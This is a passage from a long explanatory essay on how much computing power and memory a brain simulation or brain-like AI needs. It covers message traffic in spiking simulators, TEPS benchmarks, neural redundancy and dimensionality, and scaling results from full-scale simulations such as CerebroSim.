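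Every processor also has to wait for the slowest one. If the time processors need between exchanges varies randomly, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the average, the slowest of 100 processors will typically take about 13% longer than average, and the slowest of 100,000 about 22% longer. That growth is slow enough to ignore in a rough estimate. Lasting differences in workload can cause longer delays. Keeping neighbours together risks putting an unusually active region on one processor, and if that processor has twice the average work, the whole simulation takes about twice as long.

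In *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the team that used the 50-gigabyte network cards tried to reduce the waiting. They simulated 116 areas of a marmoset's cortex, with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses, on up to 174 nodes. NEST got slower as they added nodes, taking 72 seconds to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity on 58 nodes and 295 seconds on 174. In CORTEX, a simulator designed for large networks, sending messages and waiting took up over 70% of the running time on 174 nodes.

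Their own program, which they built on CORTEX, makes three main changes:

- Processors carry on without waiting for late messages. If a late spike turns out to matter, the processor goes back and recalculates the neurons it affected. All processors stop together only once every 20 time steps, or 2 milliseconds.
- The program arranges its processes in a square grid and sends each message along one column and then one row. With four processes per node on 174 nodes, each process exchanges messages directly with about 50 others instead of nearly 700. Some data has to travel twice, but the network carries fewer, larger packets, which it handles more efficiently.
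- Each brain area gets its own group of processes, with more processes for areas that have more work.

With these changes, the simulation took 18 seconds on 58 nodes and 13 on 174. This was up to 1.4 times faster than CORTEX, but tripling the number of nodes saved only about a quarter of the time. The results suggest that most of NEST's slowdown on this model was avoidable. They don't measure how communication grows with brain size, because the network stayed the same size.

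Jordan and colleagues, by contrast, found that communication took up only a small part of the running time, even on tens of thousands of nodes. The difference probably comes from speed. Their run with half a billion neurons took about five minutes per simulated second at best, so the machine had at least 300 times as long as a brain to deliver each spike. Feng and colleagues used faster processors, and their simulation ran within about a factor of ten of real time. As calculation gets faster, communication takes up a larger share of the running time. An estimate in FLOP per second is usually meant for a program that runs at the brain's own speed, where leaving out communication causes the largest error.

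### The brain's traffic in TEPS

Another approach is to measure the brain's communication directly and compare it with a computer benchmark. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used in the Graph500 benchmark. In Graph500, a computer searches outwards from a starting point through a huge random network, following every link. Some links lead to data in the same processor's memory and others to a different processor, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine moves data.

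If a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge, the brain's score is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts presents this estimate as a fairly independent complement to estimates of the brain's computing power. It doesn't rely on the retina, but it uses the same kinds of input as Carlsmith's count of synapse events, so it naturally gives a similar number. It adds a better way of measuring the computers.

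The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- Communication between neurons is what matters, and communication within them can be ignored.
- Synapses receive spikes at the same average rate as neurons fire. This would be wrong if busy neurons had unusually many or few synapses.
- A spike carries about as much information as a traversed edge. The exact timing of a spike could carry more, but doubling the number of distinguishable times adds only one bit.
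- The shape of the network makes little difference. The largest benchmark networks had about 2 × 10^12 points with an average of 32 links each, while AI Impacts gives the brain 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each.

AI Impacts defends the last assumption by pointing out that ten connected points with ten edges each are much like a single point with about ninety edges. It expects the total resources needed to grow as the number of edges times its logarithm, because specifying an edge takes more information in a larger network. By that rule, each edge needs only about 1.6 times as many resources in a brain-sized network as in one with the retina's billion synapses.

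A weaker point is that the benchmark has no deadlines. A real-time brain simulation has to deliver each batch of spikes within about a millisecond, so a machine could match the brain in TEPS and still be too slow.

When AI Impacts made the comparison, the record was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, set by the American supercomputer Sequoia. That is just above the bottom of the brain's range and about 1/30 of the top. The record dates from November 2014, so it is a lower limit on what today's machines can do.

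AI Impacts also argues that communication becomes a bigger problem as computers grow. A machine twice as large needs twice as many processors, but it needs more than twice as many links to keep them in quick contact. The table of messages seems to contradict this, since the number of messages per processor stops growing once P is far above K. But the messages also have to travel further. If processors form a three-dimensional grid and each links only to its neighbours, the average distance between two of them grows as the cube root of their number. With random wiring, the total load on the links then grows as

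P × P^(1/3) = P^(4/3)

This is the geometry behind Zhang and Sejnowski's white-matter exponent, applied to a computer's wiring. Designers can lessen the effect with more elaborate layouts, such as JUQUEEN's five-dimensional grid, which lowers the exponent to 1.2. Going from 1,000 processors to 86,000 makes the average distance data travels about 4.4 times longer in three dimensions and 2.4 times longer in five. Local wiring would reduce both figures. AI Impacts is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but for a brain-sized machine its size is probably a factor of a few.

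### Which resource runs out first

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain requires around 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. For a mouse brain, they estimate 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. They looked at two kinds of model, neither of which can form new long-term memories. One uses the simplest spiking neurons, and the other splits each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley dynamics.

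From mouse to human, the FLOP/s rise by a factor of 1,000 to 2,000 and the number of neurons by a factor of about 1,200, so the exponent is close to 1. Zanichelli and colleagues multiplied a fixed amount of computation per neuron and per synapse by the number of each. This makes the total proportional by construction, so the exponent isn't evidence about how real simulations scale. They also assumed that the links between chips are never the bottleneck, which they warn may not hold in practice.

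They name memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has grown by a factor of about 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. Over 20 years, these rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by about 110 and bandwidth between chips by about 29. Memory capacity has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

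Some of their support for the claim about links is weaker than it looks. They say Kunkel and colleagues identified bandwidth between chips as a key bottleneck, but the paper they cite is mainly about running out of memory. They also cite a better source, an analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, who found that memory bandwidth and the delay of messages between chips limited every type of neuron simulation they studied, especially for large networks with many inputs per neuron.

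Whether arithmetic or memory is the limit depends on how the program handles silent synapses. A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds needs 10^19 FLOP/s. That would take about 100,000 V100s, which would probably have enough memory as well. A program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive needs perhaps a hundredth of the arithmetic, or 1,000 V100s. But it still has to store the silent synapses, so it needs the same 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That much memory takes 16,000 to 47,000 GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, the kind that Golosio and colleagues used in their largest runs.

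Even that is probably too few. Zanichelli and colleagues' memory figure covers only the changing state of neurons and synapses, at 4 bytes per variable, and leaves out the addresses that record where each synapse leads. Their figures for synapse density and brain volume imply that a mouse brain has about 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. Storing these at NEST's 16 to 24 bytes each would take 3.5 to 5.3 terabytes instead of 1 to 2. For a simulation of this kind of the human brain, someone who relied on Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would buy ten V100s but need thousands of times as many just to hold the synapses.

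## Corrections that lower the estimate

A program needs petabytes of memory for the brain's synapses only if it has to represent every synapse. Several researchers doubt that it does, and think a scaled-up estimate could be too high by a factor of a hundred or more. Imitating many cells together takes less computing than imitating each one separately when they share the early layers of a network. An estimate scaled up from the retina also falls if the retina does more computing per gram than average brain tissue. The remaining arguments are about how the brain works and how it came to be built that way.

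### Redundant neurons

Synapses are noisy, so a single neuron can't represent a quantity very precisely. If many neurons represent the same quantity and their errors are independent, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 neurons are ten times as precise as one. A computer can store the quantity as one number. Meister told Open Philanthropy in an interview that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons for the same variable, probably because one neuron can't represent it reliably. He expects human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon, and so to need less computing power than scaling up from the retina suggests.

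Carlsmith thinks this could make the true requirement much smaller than his estimates, and would have looked into it first if he had had more time. He cites a 2017 version of Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, which describes the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons as lying in a space of about ten dimensions. If each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate, the activity of 5,000 neurons at any moment is a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. If that point always stays close to one ten-dimensional surface (a neural manifold), ten numbers are enough to approximate all 5,000 rates.

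Wärnberg and Kumar took the low dimensionality from other people's recordings and built model networks that have it. In one design, 1,000 neurons hold two variables, and the table of synaptic weights is a product of two smaller tables:

W = K × Φ

Φ computes the two variables from the neurons' activity, and K feeds them back to the neurons. Using Φ and then K takes 4,000 multiplications, compared with a million for W. A program that tracked only the two variables would need even fewer.

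### How many dimensions the cortex uses

The figure of ten dimensions may reflect the recordings more than the brain. Cortical activity takes roughly 100 milliseconds to become statistically independent of its earlier state, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so a recording of one reach contains about ten independent samples. Ten samples can't span more than ten dimensions, however many neurons an experimenter records. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026) found in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings and motivate stronger experimental tests* that randomly wired networks, measured over similarly short periods, have about the same dimensionality as recordings from primate motor cortex. They warn that even this match may only reflect the short recordings.

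The usual measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D is 10. If a few directions dominate, D is small even when the others carry useful signals. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which variances of 7, 7 and 1 produce a D of about 2.3, as do variances of 9, 3 and 3, although the activity varies in three directions in both cases.

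By this measure, the mouse cortex has far fewer dimensions than neurons, but many more than ten. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas*, recorded 125 to 520 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice facing a blank screen, and extrapolated to 10,000 neurons. They checked the method on recordings of up to 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex. Dimensionality levelled off within a few thousand neurons, at a value that was still at least in the hundreds. They also derived a formula for it:

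D ÷ N = (1 − R²)²

N is the number of neurons, and R measures the strength of recurrence. Activity becomes unstable when R reaches 1. R was above 0.8 in 93% of the identified activity states and above 0.9 in 17%. For 10,000 neurons, an R of 0.8 corresponds to about 1,300 dimensions and an R of 0.9 to about 360.

Other studies disagree about whether dimensionality levels off. Wang and colleagues found that it does in larval zebrafish, as they sampled more of the roughly 2,000 spots recorded across each fish's whole brain. *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (2024) cites a study by Manley and colleagues of up to a million mouse neurons, which reported "unbounded scaling of dimensionality with neuron number". Dahmen and colleagues note that Manley and colleagues counted every significant direction, while the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with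 low variance. Those directions can matter, since *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that information about natural scenes is present across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions.

How much computing would this save? Consider 10,000 cortical neurons with 10,000 synapses each. Suppose that a reduced program tracks only the dimensions, and that each dimension's next value depends on all the others through one multiplication each. (Real dynamics are probably more complicated, and the reduced programs in the table also leave out signals from the rest of the brain.)

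| Program | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| All synapses, computed only when spikes arrive | 10^7 to 10^8 |
| 360 dimensions, updated every millisecond | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| 360 dimensions, updated every 10 milliseconds | 1.3 × 10^7 |
| 10 dimensions, updated every millisecond | 10^5 |

With ten dimensions, the reduced program needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation. With 360, the reduction is small or absent, because most synapses are silent at any moment while the reduced program has to keep updating every variable. The program with 360 dimensions still uses far less memory, since it stores about 130,000 weights instead of 100 million.

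Redundant neurons still add information. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) analysed recordings of about 20,000 neurons in each of five mice looking at striped patterns, to measure how precisely the neurons' activity distinguishes slightly different angles. In one mouse, the information grew as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so 100 times as many neurons carried about 11 times as much. The paper's corrected averages for all five mice imply a power of about 0.7, or 27 times as much. Independent neurons would carry 100 times as much, so these neurons are partly redundant, but the information kept growing with their number. A program that left out most of the neurons would therefore lose precision unless it replaced them with something more precise.

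Correcting a retina-based estimate for redundancy also risks counting the same reduction twice. Moravec's program detects edges and motions directly, without simulating duplicate neurons, so redundancy lowers his total further only if the rest of the brain is more redundant than the retina.

### The wrong level of detail

An estimate can also be too high because it counts parts at the wrong level of detail. In Carlsmith's example of the V100 chip, counting transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second instead of about 10^14. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors but completes only about 100,000 operations per clock tick. That is about 200,000 transistors per operation, including those that store and move data.

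Simulations of old chips have the same problem. One group simulated every transistor of the 6502, a processor that originally ran at about 1 megahertz. The simulation reached 1 kilohertz on a computer with a clock speed of about 1 gigahertz, so each simulated clock cycle took about a million cycles on the computer.

These examples show that counting parts can produce an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 200,000, but they don't show that anyone has made this mistake about the brain. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole arithmetic unit. Carlsmith points out that neurons have smaller components, such as ion channels and proteins, and that a model built at the wrong level might not do the brain's tasks at all. In that case the estimate would be too low.

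Starting from a working program avoids part of the problem, since someone who had a program for one of the V100's jobs would have no reason to count transistors. But the networks that predict ganglion cells' spikes still work at the level of single neurons, and scaling them up assumes that the rest of the brain needs the same detail. An estimate based on Moravec's program is less prone to this error.

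### People with missing brain regions

A machine may not need to imitate every part of the brain. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have nearly normal intelligence, although some researchers dispute the reports of people with no symptoms at all. Surgeons have also removed or disconnected one hemisphere in patients with severe epilepsy. In a 2004 study of 71 such patients that Carlsmith cites, IQ changed by less than 15 points between surgery and follow-up in 34 of the 53 patients with scores. These patients were already seriously ill before surgery, so the study shows that most lost little more, not that half a brain is as good as a whole one.

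Leaving out parts of the brain would lower the estimate only modestly in any case. Omitting a hemisphere would at most halve it. Omitting the cerebellum, which has 80% of the brain's neurons, would divide it by five if the estimator scales by neuron count, but lower it by only about a tenth if the estimator scales by mass or energy.

Carlsmith objects to leaving out brain regions mainly because he wants an estimate for everything the brain can do. The problems that people without a cerebellum usually have suggest that tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend heavily on it. He would also be very surprised if evolution had kept large regions that use a lot of energy but do nothing necessary. A machine that only has to write or do mathematics could probably do without some regions, but he doubts that leaving them out would lower the total by a factor of ten.

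Alzheimer's disease provides a rough test of redundancy within brain regions. A 2013 study cited in Carlsmith's notes found far fewer neurons in the cortex and hippocampus of people with dementia from the disease, but no such loss in people who had the disease without symptoms. If most neurons were spare copies, one might expect more people to lose many of them and stay well. This is weak evidence, because the disease does other damage and doesn't remove neurons at random.

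### Limits that engineers don't face

The brain had to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, and grow and maintain itself. The instructions for building it also had to fit in the genome, which holds at most about a gigabyte, whereas storing one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12,500 gigabytes. Its parts were slow and unreliable, and evolution couldn't start again with better ones. Moravec thought animals were stuck with a primitive signalling mechanism, since even free-swimming bacteria have something like it. Carlsmith suggests that much of what the brain does might turn out to be easy for a computer if people understood why the brain is organised as it is.

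But tight limits also favor efficiency. Carlsmith cites a finding that cells, when building proteins, use several orders of magnitude less energy per operation than the best supercomputers. Physical processes can also do some arithmetic directly. Two electrical currents add up when their wires join, while a digital chip needs a whole circuit to add two numbers. If the brain relies on many such tricks, a computer may need a lot of arithmetic to reproduce what a neuron does with almost no resources. And since the retina evolved under the same limits, a program that does the retina's job already benefits from not having them.

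Meister expects a low figure for a different reason. People type, speak, play the piano and move in sports at only about 10 to 40 bits per second, and they take in information at similar rates when reading. He acknowledges that some tasks, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, take a lot of computing despite tiny inputs and outputs, but he sees no evidence that human tasks are like that. Still, a low output rate doesn't set an upper limit on the computing behind it, so this is mainly a reason not to assume that the limit is high.

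### Byrnes's gaming computer

Steven Byrnes makes the most specific version of the case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that a January 2023 gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate is for three years after people learn how to build such an AI, when they have had a chance to make it efficient.

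He starts from Carlsmith's count of synapse events but cuts the upper figure from 10^15 to 10^14 per second, because he thinks 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are better guesses. He allows one FLOP per event, then divides by about 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly for a chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. He compares simulating the neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do.

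Byrnes says he has no justification for the factor of 100. His conclusion holds without it if each event takes one FLOP, because 10^14 events per second then require 10^14 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOPs per event, the total would be 10^16 FLOP/s, and only the unsupported factor would reduce it to what the gaming computer can handle.

In 2025 he added a better-documented analogy. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to copy it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, although looser copies had run well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. The looser copies made small errors and needed patches for particular games, but the games were still playable.

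Memory is the weaker half of Byrnes's argument. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a large language model, and he thinks this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, or one bit per thousand synapses, instead of the petabytes that a synapse-by-synapse simulation needs. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books, and in 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. That exceeds the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the computer, but he kept his overall conclusion.

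Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts of AI hardware, objected to an early draft. According to Byrnes, Cannell thought that compressing the brain's memory so heavily would greatly increase the computing needed to use it. He also found it implausible that a language model stores 100 times more than a person's knowledge of language, given that people are more capable. Byrnes answered the first point by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per step to run and update. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work at his estimated rate and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses ten times as much per thought. But this treats one step of GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought, which Byrnes calls a vague analogy. He replied to the second point that people are better at working out how to do new things, which doesn't require more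 stored knowledge.

He worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more computing power. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also much less optimistic at the time. The median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his limit, for a test he considered easier.

### Savings for imitations and emulations

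Replacing redundant neurons with a few variables, simulating the brain in less detail, and writing its algorithms directly for a chip are largely the same saving under different descriptions, so it would be a mistake to multiply all these savings together. Most of that saving is also available only if the imitation just has to perform tasks.

| Argument | Imitation that performs tasks | Emulation |
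|---|---|---|
| Redundant neurons | Can replace groups of neurons with fewer variables | Can do so only if the dynamics stay the same |
| Wrong level of detail | Can use any level that gets the task done | Has to keep the level at which the brain's dynamics arise |
| Missing regions | Can leave out whatever its tasks don't need | Would probably have the impairments of a person without them |
| Evolution's limits | Can use a different design | Keeps the brain's design, but on faster and more reliable parts |
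| Byrnes's direct algorithms | Can use them once someone understands them | Can't use them in place of the brain's own dynamics |

A program that tracked only the manifold's variables couldn't reproduce the slow learning of activity patterns outside the manifold. Wärnberg and Kumar set out to explain an experiment in which monkeys controlled a device with their brain activity. The monkeys learned quickly when the task required patterns on the existing manifold, and slowly or not at all when it required patterns outside it. In Wärnberg and Kumar's model networks, patterns on the manifold needed almost no change to the synapses, while patterns outside it needed a complete rewiring, which the program couldn't reproduce because it would have no synapses.

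An emulation may also have little room for approximation. In the formula from Dahmen and colleagues, raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts the number of dimensions almost fourfold, so a small error in the overall strength of the synapses could greatly change the activity.

Carlsmith gives separate odds for a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain. This requirement rules out summarizing groups of neurons but is less strict than full emulation. He estimates about a 15% chance that such a model needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s and about a 25% chance that it needs more than 10^17.

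## Checking the estimate against full-scale simulations

Supercomputers can now run a network with one simulated neuron for each of the 86 billion in a human brain. None of these networks does what a brain does, so the computing power they use can't confirm an estimate based on the retina. But researchers can measure how much more computing power the networks need as they get larger, which tests the premise that the computing power needed grows in proportion to size.

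### The largest runs

Most of these networks use a very simple model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level, jumps when a spike arrives, and triggers a new spike when it crosses a threshold.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describe a network of 86 billion such neurons that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built. The team based the network's large-scale wiring on brain scans of one of the researchers. They report 47.8 trillion synapses, but their average input counts (1,000 per neuron in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum) imply only about 24 trillion connections. They probably count each connection as two synapses because it acts through two kinds of receptor.

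*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses. The program, also called CerebroSim, ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. This simulation is the best test of proportional growth so far.

In 2025, American and Japanese researchers ran a far smaller but much more detailed simulation, of a mouse cortex, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* says the simulation tracks ion flows and voltage in many compartments of each neuron's branches. The figure for its speed is less reliable than the others because it comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

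The Jülich group's cortex-sized network was still a projection when Golosio and colleagues described it, although Tangermann writes as if the group had already shown it running on the JUPITER supercomputer. The largest network Golosio and colleagues simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For bigger machines, they had four processes each build a share of the full network and left the rest unbuilt. This measures memory use and set-up time but doesn't simulate any activity.

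| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Many compartments | About 32 times slower than real time |
| Fudan digital brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 65 times slower at 7 spikes per second, 119 times at 30 |
| Jülich cortex-sized network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Simple spiking neurons | Projection only |
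| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Leaky integrate-and-fire | Not stated |

The Jülich projection looks reasonable in terms of memory. JUPITER has 23,536 chips with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory each, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). For 100 trillion synapses, that is about 23 bytes per synapse, compared with about 25 in the runs on Leonardo.

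### Growing a network 128 times

In their weak-scaling test, Feng and colleagues enlarged the network along with the machine, which grew from 144 nodes to 18,432. Each node always had about 4.7 million neurons, so the network grew from about 670 million neurons to all 86 billion.

When the machine grew 128-fold, its throughput grew about 116-fold, from 0.21 to 24.44 PFlop/s (a PFlop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), an efficiency of 91%. Multiplying the machine time measured on 144 nodes by 128 would therefore have given an estimate only about 10% too low.

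With start-up and shutdown included, the efficiency drops to 77%, and the same calculation would have been about 23% too low. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a relatively fixed overhead. But an overhead that took the same time at every size would bring the efficiency closer to 100%, so start-up and shutdown must take longer on the larger machine.

These results correspond to scaling exponents of about 1.02 for the simulation itself and 1.05 for the whole job. If they held over a 100,000-fold increase in size, an exponent of 1.02 would add about 25% to a proportional estimate, and 1.05 would add about 80%. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Fudan work, call the computing requirements of full-scale simulation "exponential", but CerebroSim's measurements show growth nearly proportional to size.

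The program does use the hardware poorly. Each LineShine node can do up to 120.6 trillion floating-point operations per second, so 18,432 of them have a theoretical peak of 2,223 PFlop/s. CerebroSim sustained 1.1% of that peak. It reached only about 1.2% of peak on 144 nodes, so almost none of the waste comes from the network's size. Fetching scattered synapses from memory is slow on any number of nodes. An estimator would therefore multiply the FLOP/s figure by about 90 to get the peak speed of the machine needed, whatever the scaling exponent.

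CerebroSim compares large networks with very large ones, so it doesn't show what happens when a program first has to spread beyond a single chip. Even the smallest network ran as 2,304 separate processes, each with its own share of the neurons, so it already had to send spikes between nodes, whereas a retina program fits on one chip and sends none.

### Why messages didn't take over

On the full machine, the network ran as 294,912 processes. If the wiring were random, each process would have to send spikes to all the others, since its roughly 290,000 neurons have more than 300 million synapses in total. In CerebroSim, a process sent spikes to 18,984 others on average, or about 6% of them, with a range of 224 to 91,856.

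The number is low because most pairs of regions have no direct link. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan, and used scans to estimate how strongly each pair of voxels is connected. In the Fudan network, which Lu and colleagues built in a similar way, only 0.72% of voxel pairs have any connection.

Even so, the average number of recipients per process rose at least eightfold from 144 nodes to the full-size network, since a process on 144 nodes can have at most 2,303. The program used two methods to keep this from slowing the simulation.

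CerebroSim's average message was only 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent alone, such a message would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth. CerebroSim therefore sends fewer, larger packets by passing messages along a chain of processes and combining all those going to the same next stop, much as the marmoset simulation described earlier did.

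It also uses the time signals take to travel through the brain. A spike in the model takes effect an average of 76 time steps after it is fired, and sometimes as many as 354. The program first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses any spare network capacity to send later ones early. The receiving process holds each spike until its proper time, so the results don't change, but most of the communication happens while the processors are busy calculating. The Fudan network has no such delays, so it couldn't use this method.

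Feng and colleagues compared their method with a version built on MPI, the standard library for passing messages between processes. That version sent every spike to every process, as the 2014 version of NEST did. Their method made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster.

### Synapses made from random numbers

Sparse wiring also shrinks the index that each process uses to look up an arriving spike's targets. If each index had an entry of only 4 bytes for every neuron in the brain, the indexes for one node's 16 processes would take 5.5 terabytes, nearly ten times the node's memory. CerebroSim instead limits each process's index to neurons that have targets in that process. In a test on 144 nodes, this cut total memory use to 65% of the original.

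Regenerating the synapses as needed, as GeNN does, cut it further, to 21.8%. A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. When a neuron fires, the program works out that neuron's seed and uses it to generate the neuron's targets, weights and delays. It then delivers the spike and discards these values, since the same seed will reproduce them the next time the neuron fires. Feng and colleagues report that regenerating the synapses has a negligible effect on running time.

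Regeneration saves memory, but it probably isn't what kept the growth proportional. Storing 100 trillion synapses in full would take the 1.6 petabytes calculated earlier, but the 18,432 nodes together have 10.6 petabytes. The compact index matters more for growth, because a full index would get larger on every node.

Golosio and colleagues' estimates for Leonardo suggest that this kind of overhead levels off, like the number of messages per spike, once there are more processes than connections per neuron. Each neuron in that network has 11,250 inputs, and the estimated memory per GPU stopped rising at about 12,000 GPUs.

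### Where growth stops being proportional

Feng and colleagues also ran strong-scaling tests, in which they kept the network the same size and added nodes. With perfect efficiency, four times as many nodes would finish the job in a quarter of the time.

| Part of the brain | Nodes | Neurons per node at the end | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 4,608 to 18,432 | 4.7 million | 94% |
| Half | 2,304 to 9,216 | 4.7 million | 93% |
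| Half | 2,304 to 18,432 | 2.3 million | 71% |
| Quarter | 576 to 9,216 | 2.3 million | 90% |

The half-brain network dropped to 71% partly because each node no longer had enough calculation to do while messages were travelling. The number of nodes also matters, because the quarter-brain network ended with just as few neurons per node but stayed at 90% on half as many nodes.

These two results give a rough exponent of 1.34 for a machine with little work per node. If both networks were about equally efficient at the start, doubling the network and the machine together raised the machine time per neuron by about 27%. A single doubling is too little evidence to apply that exponent to a 100,000-fold increase, but it suggests that the exponent of 1.02 depends on each node having plenty of work. Speeding up a simulation means spreading the same brain over more nodes, so a simulation that must run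 as fast as a real brain is more likely to have too little work per node.

Other programs have scaled less well. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) reports weak-scaling efficiencies of 36% and 53% for an artificial network with 1,000 connections per neuron. It cautions that single measurements on shared computers can't establish a scaling law, and that adding machines isn't enough to make an 86-billion-neuron simulation feasible.

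Lu and colleagues at Fudan compared a network with brain-like wiring to an artificial one in which each voxel connects to only two neighbours. The brain-like network ran more slowly, even though both had the same number of neurons, synapses and GPUs. Uneven workloads also caused delays. In one test at a normal firing rate, the slowest GPU took 1.59 times as long as the average.

Differences between programs can be much larger than any of these effects. Lu and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes two simulations on Japan's K computer:

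- One had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses and took 2,481 seconds per simulated second on 82,944 nodes.
- The other had 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses and took 322 seconds on 63,504 nodes.

The larger network used about 1/22 as much machine time per synapse. Its wiring depended on the distance between neurons, and its program kept neighbouring neurons together. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but an exponent estimated from these two points alone would imply that larger brains need less machine time per synapse.

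### The size of a brain

Nowotny distinguishes a simulation the size of a brain from a simulation of the brain. CerebroSim is closer to the first, because it has a realistic number of neurons but much else about it is unrealistic.

The program connects individual neurons mostly at random, because the scans show only how strongly one voxel connects to another, and each cortical voxel contains about 870,000 neurons. The network doesn't perform any task. To show that the network's activity is plausible, Feng and colleagues present the firing of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, under settings meant to represent a healthy brain and one with epilepsy.

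The Fudan team came closer to reproducing behaviour, though not very close. A volunteer in a brain scanner rated how pleasant a series of pictures were. Rather than give the model the pictures, the researchers worked out what input would make its visual area match the scan, fed that in and simulated the rest of the brain. Across the brain, the correlation between the model's activity and the real scan averaged about 0.5. The simulation didn't produce ratings itself. A separate statistical model, trained on the volunteer's scans, predicted the ratings from the simulated activity, with a correlation of 0.575.

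That experiment also gives little evidence about the value of simulating a brain at full scale. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to the scans using 200 million neurons with about 100 synapses each. They report that an arbitrarily larger network sampled from the same fitted settings produces very similar scan signals. If a network 1/430 the size of a brain can match the scan about as well, the match isn't evidence that the other neurons do anything useful.

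The measured exponents still describe these programs despite Nowotny's objection. If a more realistic neuron needs 100 times as much arithmetic, it needs that increase whether the simulation uses 144 nodes or 18,432, so the exponent barely changes. It might move closer to 1, since the extra calculation would give messages more time to arrive. A missing feature would change the exponent only if it stopped the shortcuts from working, for example by linking many more regions directly.

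One of those shortcuts would no longer work if the synapses could learn. CerebroSim's synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little biological evidence to set the learning rules for a whole brain. The seed can reproduce a learning synapse's starting weight, but to recover its weight after an hour of activity, the program would have to replay that hour or store the result.

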